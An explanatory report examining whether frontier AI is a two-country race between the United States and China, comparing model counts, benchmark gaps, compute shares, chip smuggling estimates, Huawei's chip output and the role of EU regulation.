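# Is AI a two-country race between the United States and China, and does regulation elsewhere shape it?

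## What the claim of a two-country race says, and how a law elsewhere could matter

The United States and China produce most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and hold most of the computing power behind them. Politicians, investors and analysts often describe this as a race between two countries. Many also say that other places, especially the European Union, can't compete because of their own regulations.

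JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a May 2026 report for the bank's corporate clients, lists "This is fundamentally a two-country race" among its key takeaways. It rates the United States and China against each other on seven dimensions, from chips and energy to finance and military use, and concludes that the American lead is real but fragile. The ratings are the bank's own qualitative judgements and cover no third country, so the report is more useful as a statement of the claim than as a test of it. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, takes much the same view in *The AI Balance of Power*, where he calls the AI world "currently bipolar".

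Whether they are right, and whether anybody's laws have much to do with it, depends on what counts as taking part.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its time. Most are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and generate text, including computer code. "Large" refers to how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, a model contains. These models now have trillions of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers.

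Developers train a model in two stages. First, software adjusts the model's parameters step by step so that it better predicts an enormous dataset. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. Much of the recent improvement comes from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news summary of an international expert assessment.

All this takes compute, meaning arithmetic on specialised chips, which is counted in single operations called FLOPs. The legal blog Inside Privacy, citing the same assessment, reports that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOPs in 2025. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, 10^26 operations would take one chip roughly 8,000 years, or 30,000 chips a little over three months.

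Developers pay for this because of scaling laws, the observation that models improve at predictable rates as their size, data and computing power grow. They also pay to run the models after training, and JPMorganChase points out that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more compute than building it did.

A frontier developer needs more capital than all but a few companies anywhere can raise. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It has raised $141 billion and has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration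 Statement* (2026), filed in November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. For comparison, the Council of Economic Advisers puts total private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 at roughly $50 billion in the EU and over $470 billion in the United States.

Aleph Alpha, a German company that investors once hoped would be the country's answer to OpenAI, shows what the gap means in practice. It had raised more than $500 million when it gave up building large general-purpose models in mid-2024. Costs were lower then, but that sum would cover about ten days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in 2026. Tech Trenches' blog post *Europe Regulated Itself Out of the AI Race* blames regulation, as its title suggests, but it reports a commercial reason from Aleph Alpha's chief executive,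 Jonas Andrulis, who said that merely having a European language model was not a viable business.

Staff and data are the remaining inputs. Staff are hard to count because the result depends heavily on who is classed as an AI professional. One estimate gives the EU about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States, and another gives it about a third of the American density of AI talent. Training data includes text that contains personal information and copyrighted works, so privacy and copyright law affect model-building.

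### Building, releasing and using

A company can build a model in one country, release it in a second and withhold it from a third. It can release the model as an app, as an interface through which other firms build products, or as a download of the model's parameters (an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run). A country can also have many AI users without having a developer of its own.

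The EU comes close to that description. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), which compares jurisdictions using published figures, puts individuals' use of generative AI in the EU at 109% of the American level and business adoption of AI at 101%. The EU is at only 9% of the American level on large-scale models and 5% on AI chips per head. The 109% is a Microsoft estimate, and a difference of a few points means little, but no plausible error would close such a large gap between using AI and building it.

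*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Because these models already existed, the delays are evidence about which models Europeans could use and when, but not direct evidence about where anyone builds them.

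The supplier's government, as well as the customer's, can restrict where a model is available. China blocks American models from operating on its territory, as JPMorganChase notes. In June 2026, American restrictions cut European businesses and governments off from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Washington lifted the ban within weeks, according to the technology news site The Recursive.

### Three claims in one phrase

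"Two-country race" can mean that only developers in the United States and China build frontier models. A single frontier model from Paris or Seoul would refute that claim.

The claim can also mean that only those two countries hold the computing power. Whether that is true may depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner, because a data centre in Frankfurt can belong to a company in Seattle. American providers control around 72% of the European cloud market, according to *AI power play*, an article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz for the broadcaster Euronews. Some of that capacity is European by location but American by owner.

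The claim can also mean that only those two countries determine how fast the best models improve and who is ahead. This version dominates argument in Washington. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported for Fox Business that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", puts the American lead over China at six to nine months and warns that overregulation could lose it. He is worried about regulation from Washington, so a European law would matter to his argument only if it changed what American laboratories do.

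One of these claims can be true while another is false. A country might build a good model a year late without changing the pace. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, yet it leads the world in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and its export controls help keep the best machines out of China. Segal thinks the building claim could become stronger over time, because countries that are behind may never catch up if models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI starts to speed up AI research. His argument depends only on resource needs and feedback, so it would hold even if Europe had no technology law.

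### The charge against Europe's rules

Batista Cabanas and Heinz give the usual form of the opposing view. They write that the EU is losing "on nearly every key metric except regulation", and they compare Europe's three notable models with forty American ones. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* goes further, saying that the EU's general law on AI "appears designed to widen" the gap in models.

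American officials make the same case in more threatening terms. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told reporters that Europe has the talent, universities and financial institutions, but that expensive energy and "far too onerous" regulations hold it back (Kyiv Post, *US to Europe*).

In the Euronews article, Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network, like Helberg, wants fewer rules, and he wants Brussels to stop thinking about how to regulate. But he says the biggest hurdle for European AI companies is finance, which is on Helberg's list of things Europe already has. Parsons adds that only about 18% of European venture capital crosses a border within Europe. If Parsons is right, repealing the rules would leave the main obstacle in place.

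### How a law could matter

A law elsewhere could matter most directly by raising the cost of building models. Compliance takes lawyers, documentation and sometimes the removal of data, and much of that costs about the same for a small firm as for a giant. According to Tech Trenches, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, told the French National Assembly in May 2026 that privacy law, copyright law and the AI Act together favour American giants that can absorb the cost. His company would gain from lighter rules, but he is also one of the few people who have tried to build large models under the current ones. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that varying readings of privacy and copyright law also limit developers' choice of datasets in some EU countries, and that companies often fall back on non-EU data or foreign models.

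A law can also delay the release of AI tools, as in GovAI's figures. The delay hurts users first. It might hurt builders later, if local firms get the best tools late, but this effect is less direct and needs its own evidence.

Investors may stay away because they expect fines, delays or a smaller market. This effect is hard to detect, because a shortage of capital looks the same whatever its cause. Lovable, a fast-growing AI company, has a Swedish founder and a Swedish team but is registered in Delaware. Parsons attributes the registration to easier access to American money. Someone else could attribute it to regulation, and the registration alone would not show which explanation is right.

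A developer can train a model abroad without moving its company or its researchers, because it can rent a data centre in another country. "Where a model is built" can therefore mean at least three things: where the company is registered, where its staff work, or where the chips are. A law may change one of these without changing the others.

Finally, a law may change what the leaders do everywhere. In what is called the Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than keeping separate products. The Centre for European Reform (2024) thought this might happen with the EU's rules on general-purpose models, since developers want their models widely used and many models improve with user feedback. It is the only way the EU could change the pace of the race without hosting a frontier laboratory. GovAI's figures are some evidence against a strong form of the effect,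 because companies treated Europe differently from the United States in one release out of nine.

The Brussels effect is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Europe's rules drove the laboratories away. If developers in California follow the rules too, the rules also burden them, which makes the rules a weaker explanation for why Europe in particular lacks laboratories.

### Rules that follow the customer, and rules that stay with the act

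How much a law affects AI development in other countries depends largely on what makes it apply to a company. Some laws apply based on where a company offers its product. A firm that serves people in the EU has to follow EU privacy law, whether its engineers work in Berlin or San Francisco. To avoid that law, it would have to stop serving those customers, because moving its laboratory would make no difference.

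The EU's fines on American companies illustrate this principle. The technology site TechSpot lists fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in April 2025, both under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States. Tech Trenches notes that Meta changed the legal basis for its transfers and continued them. Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, has warned, according to TechSpot, that Europe will have no part in the AI economy if huge fines and shifting rules drive American companies away. But the firms he has in mind supply data, data centres and chips, so his threat is about Europe's access to AI rather than its ability to build its own.

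Other rules apply according to where something happens, and copyright is the main example. Training involves copying works, and whether a copy needs permission generally depends on the law of the country where the developer makes it. A developer who dislikes one country's copyright law can make the copies in another and, unless another rule prevents it, sell the finished model in both. Building permits and electricity prices similarly depend on where a data centre is located.

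When training has moved abroad, a place-based rule is therefore a more likely cause than a market-based one, which gives a laboratory no reason to leave as long as it wants the customers. A market-based rule is still a possible cause, because it can burden local firms more than foreign ones. A European start-up usually finds its first customers at home and cannot skip its own market, while an American company can sell in the United States for a year and enter Europe when it is ready to comply. This is roughly Mensch's complaint.

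### What would show that a law was the cause

The fact that a region has strict laws and no frontier laboratory is very little evidence that the laws are the reason, because most of the world has no frontier laboratory and most of it has nothing like the AI Act. Testing whether the law matters requires comparing the region with otherwise similar places that lack it.

The UK kept its own version of the EU's privacy law after Brexit, so the two texts are broadly alike, yet GovAI found more delays in the EU. GovAI's researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the rules apply to language models. That explanation is an inference, but the comparison rules out the wording of the law as the main reason for the difference.

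Economists often add a second comparison, over time, in a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose investment in AI start-ups grew by 20% in the countries with a new law and by 50% in similar countries without it. The estimated effect of the law is a shortfall of 30 percentage points, which is correct only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. The United States is a poor comparison for Europe because its capital markets were already much deeper.

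The count of three European models against forty American ones is for 2024, and the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025. The Act could have deterred developers and investors in advance, but showing that would require separate evidence.

China is the hardest case for the idea that regulation explains why a country lacks frontier AI developers. In JPMorganChase's assessment, Chinese developers work under state oversight of algorithms, content and data flows that has no direct American equivalent. They are still close to the frontier, so heavy regulation alone is evidently not enough to keep frontier developers from emerging. It might still make the difference in a place with less money and fewer chips. Testing that would require comparing places with similar capital and computing power but different laws.

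## Which countries build the leading models

Most published counts of AI models by country draw on the same database, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. The United States and China together account for most of the models in these counts, but the United States comes first in some and China in others.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea has five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, counts 164 models for the same year, of which 79 are Chinese and 68 American.

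### Why the order flips

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it sets a record on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for AI models), has more than a million monthly users, costs more than about a million dollars to train, has thousands of citations or is historically important. Epoch's staff can also add a model at their discretion.

Epoch AI defines two other categories by training compute alone. Its "frontier" models were among the ten largest by that measure when they were released, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word. Its "large-scale" models used more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

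Akimitsu calls the 164 models frontier models, but they can't all have been in the top ten on release, because that would have taken a new entrant every two or three days for a year. The best-known Chinese models of 2025, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, mostly used around 4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. They easily pass the large-scale threshold, though. The sample is therefore probably the large-scale list or something close to it.

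On a list like that, a mid-sized model counts as much as the best model. China has 49 fewer models on Stanford's list than on Akimitsu's, while the United States has only 18 fewer. The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies release many capable mid-sized models that don't meet any of the criteria for being notable.

The American total may also be too low because some companies keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI has no training-compute figure for several leading American models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but has one for most of the Chinese open-weight models, so a list that selects by compute could easily miss some American models.

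The dates of the data differ too. Stanford HAI took its snapshot in February 2026, Akimitsu used data from July, and Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. For example, the figure of 40 American models for 2024, which critics of Europe's rules often quote, comes from the previous edition of the AI Index. The new edition describes the 50 American models of 2025 as a decline, so the 2024 figure must have risen above 50 since then.

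For these reasons, neither count is good evidence about whether the United States or China is ahead, though both are better evidence that few of the models come from other countries. The two countries have about 84% of the models in Stanford's count (80 of 95, if no model is counted twice) and 90% in Akimitsu's.

AI companies are spread across countries much more widely than large models. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identifies 1,246 companies that produce AI products or services in 32 economies, with China and the United States again the largest. The database includes makers of applications, data tools and cloud services, so a country can have many AI companies but no frontier developer.

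### How concentrated model-building is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two holders scores 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score.

In Akimitsu's 2025 sample, for example, China has 79 of the 164 models, a share of 48.17%, which squares to about 2,320. The American share is 41.46%, which squares to about 1,719. Together, the two countries contribute about 4,040 to the sum of squared shares.

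The other 17 models barely change the index. They would add 108 points if they all came from one country and about 6 if they came from 17 different countries. The index for 2025 is therefore between 4,046 and 4,147, about the score that two and a half countries with equal shares would produce.

Akimitsu puts the concentration index at about 2,977 for 2023, equivalent to between three and four equal countries, and at about 5,539 for 2026. Taken at face value, the 2026 figure indicates one dominant country rather than a close two-country race. Two equal countries would score 5,000, and a score of 5,539 requires one country to have at least 55% of the models.

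The index of 5,539 cannot be taken at face value because it rests on 23 models released up to July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. If each model belongs to one country, the 23 models must be split 16, 6 and 1 to give that figure. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The increase in the index from 2023 to 2025 is much better evidence of concentration because it rests on 121 models in 2023 and 164 in 2025.

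Measured by company, the index was about 490 in 2025, the same as if about twenty developers of equal size shared the field. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Developers therefore face a lot of competition, but most of them are under American or Chinese jurisdiction. A new law in either country can affect dozens of developers at once, while the failure of any one company would hardly change its country's share.

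OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Google released 12, together more than half of the American total, according to Stanford HAI. LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five.

### Which country Google DeepMind belongs to

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is based in London but belongs to Google, a Californian company. The choice to count its models as British, American or both has little effect on the American total but a very large effect on the British one.

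Stanford HAI says it assigns a model to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a model can count for two countries. Under that rule, the UK should get credit for models whose papers DeepMind's London researchers co-wrote, but HAI lists only one notable British model for 2025. If all 12 of Google's models also counted as British, the UK would have 12 or 13 and rank third, well ahead of South Korea. The chart evidently treats most of the Gemini models as American only.

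Epoch AI writes that every model at the frontier since 2023 "has been developed in the United States". This is true only if models credited to more than one country count as American, because Epoch's table lists the Gemini models under the United States and another country. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, has the highest score in the table, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Splitting credit for a model equally among the countries associated with it seems fair. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* does this when adding up estimated training compute by country, and the United States and China still have nearly all of it. But the totals can include only models with a compute estimate, and Epoch's table has none for the recent Gemini models. Without an estimate, Britain's half of each one adds nothing to its share.

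Whether Gemini counts as American or British depends on the purpose of the count. It is American for questions about control, because Google funds it and decides where and when to release it. Google DeepMind's London staff matter more for whether people can do frontier research under European-style privacy law, because the UK kept its version of that law after leaving the EU. They are weaker evidence about whether a new laboratory could start there today, since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years before the law took effect.

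### How far apart the best models are

In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, and Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. It calculates a score for each model from these votes, much like a chess rating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview had 1,464.

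The percentage doesn't mean much, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any predictions, which depend only on the difference in points. Under the standard chess formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests, so a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of them.

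The best model from France's Mistral scored 1,416, which was 48 points behind the best Chinese model. China trailed the United States by about the same margin. Mistral's model should still have won 38% of the votes against Claude Opus 4.6.

Those votes measure which answers people like, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate a very good model from a slightly better one. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, also question the ranking itself, arguing that developers can privately test several variants of a model and that training on Arena data raises a model's score there.

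Other methods gave different gaps even in the same month. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared three sources of test results in March and put the American lead between 1.4% and 6.8%. It also found that developers overstated their own models' results by about five percentage points on average, but the difference between American and Chinese developers wasn't statistically significant. Overstatement by Chinese companies therefore doesn't seem to explain why the gap looked small.

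The reported gap kept shrinking through the summer and early autumn. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, that the gap was 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. By 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure was in line with other rankings at the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that on 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on an index from Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models.

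Two months after the China Daily article, the same company's ranking looked very different, with no Chinese model in the top ten. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) gives the early December scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, 28% below the leader.

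New American models had come out and Artificial Analysis had replaced its tests at the end of October, but no Chinese model had become worse. Qi writes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version. The new version has more real software engineering, scientific work and difficult reasoning, and more questions that the public can't see. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The tests are mostly text-based and mostly in English, so the index measures only part of what users in China might want from a model.

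Qi thinks the change was reasonable, because what matters now is whether a model can complete long, complicated tasks by itself. *How far behind are open models?* offers independent support for this view. It compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks in May 2026. The open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. An index that adds private questions should therefore show a wider gap, as this one did.

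Qi's article and the May comparison make it likely that the summer gaps were small partly because the tests were easier and more familiar. Neither shows that 28% is the true size of the gap, since that figure, like the Arena percentage, depends on how the scale was built.

### The gap in months

The gap between models is easier to interpret in time than in points. It can be measured by how long ago the leading models reached a trailing model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a separate estimate for cyber skills such as finding security flaws. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures.

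| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that open-weight and closed models complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills of open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
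| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo and the closed frontier, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Only the first row compares the two countries directly. The others are still useful because the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, but China also has closed models. On Arena in March, China's best closed model was ten points ahead of its best open-weight one. The last two rows also show that not all open-weight models are Chinese. Ergo is American, and it was almost three months further behind than Kimi.

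A three-month lag can be consistent with twelfth place and an 18-point deficit if the leaders are improving quickly, because they can gain many points in that time. The choice of tests also affects the comparison.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a Chinese model scores 47 in October, and American models scored 45 in May and 50 in July. The lag is five months measured from the weaker American model and three months from the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to draw smooth trend lines through both countries' results and measure the distance between them. This method treats both sides alike, but it can hide a sudden improvement, and scaling01 concedes that it might underrate the original Kimi K3.

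Chan, who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, said that China's top models were behind by "several months or more". It is hard to estimate the lag much more precisely. Nearly all of these estimates fall between three and ten months, and none shows a Chinese model ahead.

Comparisons for developers outside the United States and China are fewer and older. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about the same, so Mistral was at least six months behind American developers. Alibaba's Qwen3, released a week before Mistral's model, scored about 139. The margin of error on Mistral's score overlaps with Alibaba's, so this is only weak evidence that Mistral was also behind China.

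### Which models people use

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its activity in July 2026 and American models about 33%, which leaves about 1% for the rest of the world.

Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform. OpenRouter is also unusual because it doesn't handle requests from people using ChatGPT or the Claude app, or from businesses that connect directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its customers want to switch easily between models, so they probably care more about price than most. Open-weight models do well on price. Mozilla found in September that the best one cost 60% as much as the leading closed model.

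Akimitsu points out that China leads in both the usage figures and the release counts. They may agree because they share a bias. A list of large-scale models and a platform for price-conscious developers both favour a country that produces many good, cheap models, even if its best model is some months behind.

OpenRouter's usage shares also don't show whose computers ran the models. A Chinese open-weight model may run on American chips in an American data centre.

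## Computing power and the American licences that ration it

China builds about as many large AI models as the United States but has far fewer of the chips that train and run them. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by the most complete estimate. Other published ratios are five to one and more than ten to one, and they differ mostly because they cover different things.

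### Location, ownership and known clusters

The United States and China together host 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS updated the index in August 2026, but the 90% comes from a June 2025 note by Epoch AI. Epoch estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work as one computer) and China 15%.

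*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same two shares, but as shares of "total performance in our dataset", which covers only the clusters researchers found. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound because China publishes so little about its computing infrastructure. China's real share wasn't necessarily above 15%, though, because lists of large sites also miss many American chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 giant data centres in July 2026, three of them in China. All the tracked sites together, including unfinished ones, amounted to only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

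Epoch AI's newer estimate uses customs records, so it doesn't depend on finding data centres. The records are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit. The estimate then adds the chips China makes for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

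The American share of AI computing power is rising. Ho (何, 2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US holds over 70% of global AI compute and is widening its lead over China"), reports that the United States accounted for 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. Ho also reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If those chips supply 10% of the computing power, the average chip in China is a little over half as powerful as the average chip worldwide.

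Epoch AI has also estimated who owns the chips, wherever they are. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had over 70%, and Google alone had about 25%.

| What Epoch AI counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
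| AI compute acquired since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies only) | just over 5% |

### Smuggled and rented chips

The ownership estimate leaves out chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any AI chip that matches the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100.

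Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then, out of some 22 million worldwide. The smuggled chips would raise its share from 5–6% to 8–9%, or to between 7% and 13% across the confidence range. They could explain part of the gap between the 5% and 10% estimates, because an estimate based on customs records could include many of them. The importing country may record a server that the exporting country never reported. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

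Epoch AI blended two estimates to reach its figure of 660,000. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total on the assumption that investigators detect perhaps a quarter of smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000.

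Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses about what nobody has seen. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Most of the allegations haven't been proved in court.

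The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks a lot of smuggling continued in 2026. In *No Red Flags*, published in the firm's newsletter, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. They acknowledge that China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and that ordinary servers account for some of the gap. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

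None of these estimates includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a Beijing laboratory trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, an estimate by location counts the chips as Malaysian, and an estimate by ownership assigns them to the data centre's owner. China can therefore use more computing power than any of these measures shows, but nobody has published how much more.

### One leader

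Even so, the United States has most of the computing power, with 72%. That share alone adds 5,184 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, more than the 5,000 that two countries with equal shares would score together. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of AI compute since 2022, nearly twice as much as China. Each of them has only a small part of that 18%, and American cloud companies own some of it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that even Germany, Japan and France had only marginal roles.

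China can build models only three to ten months behind the best with a tenth of the world's AI compute because a single training run takes a small part of a large country's chips. About 30,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. If the median smuggling estimate is right, China had about sixty times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

American companies also use their chips for many things besides frontier models. Epoch AI notes that Google and Meta need them to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and cloud companies rent many of theirs to other businesses. American AI developers also have more paying customers to serve. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese prices are lower, so the gap in use must be smaller than the gap in revenue.

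A chip shortage probably limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and how many users it can serve, well before it stops the laboratory from training a good model.

### What Huawei can replace

If China can't buy enough American chips, it has to make its own, and its leading chip designer is Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is much weaker, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips that year would be less than 4% of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Across Epoch AI's confidence ranges, the share is at most 6%.

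The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its processors are also harder to improve, because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC.

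These comparisons use the chips' theoretical processing power. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier. It may be narrower for some work, such as generating text, where memory speed often matters more than processor speed. If Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

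This may be one reason why the developer DeepSeek plans to use Huawei chips to run its models but not to train them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia and currently has no plans to use them for training. That many chips would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Huawei has its own data centre in the same region, at Horinger. Epoch AI estimated its size from satellite photographs, company disclosures and a model of its cooling equipment. It counted a building as operational once it saw signs such as turning fans on the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The site is now about 7% of the size of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This large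 Chinese project, which runs on Chinese chips, is still small by American standards, though comparing two sites doesn't measure the two countries' total computing power.

### Suppliers outside both countries

Most of these chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The most advanced factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are among the main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Even Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites.

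A crisis in Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the US is.

Chips show most clearly that AI isn't a two-country business. No one in the United States or China could build a frontier model on today's chips if Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines hadn't helped make them. But these suppliers can't freely choose their customers. American law claims authority over many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, so Washington can often decide where a chip from Taiwan may go.

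### Chip licences in a shortage

The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the new rules. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but then China restricted imports of the chip. China's low share of the world's computing power is therefore partly a result of China's own policy.

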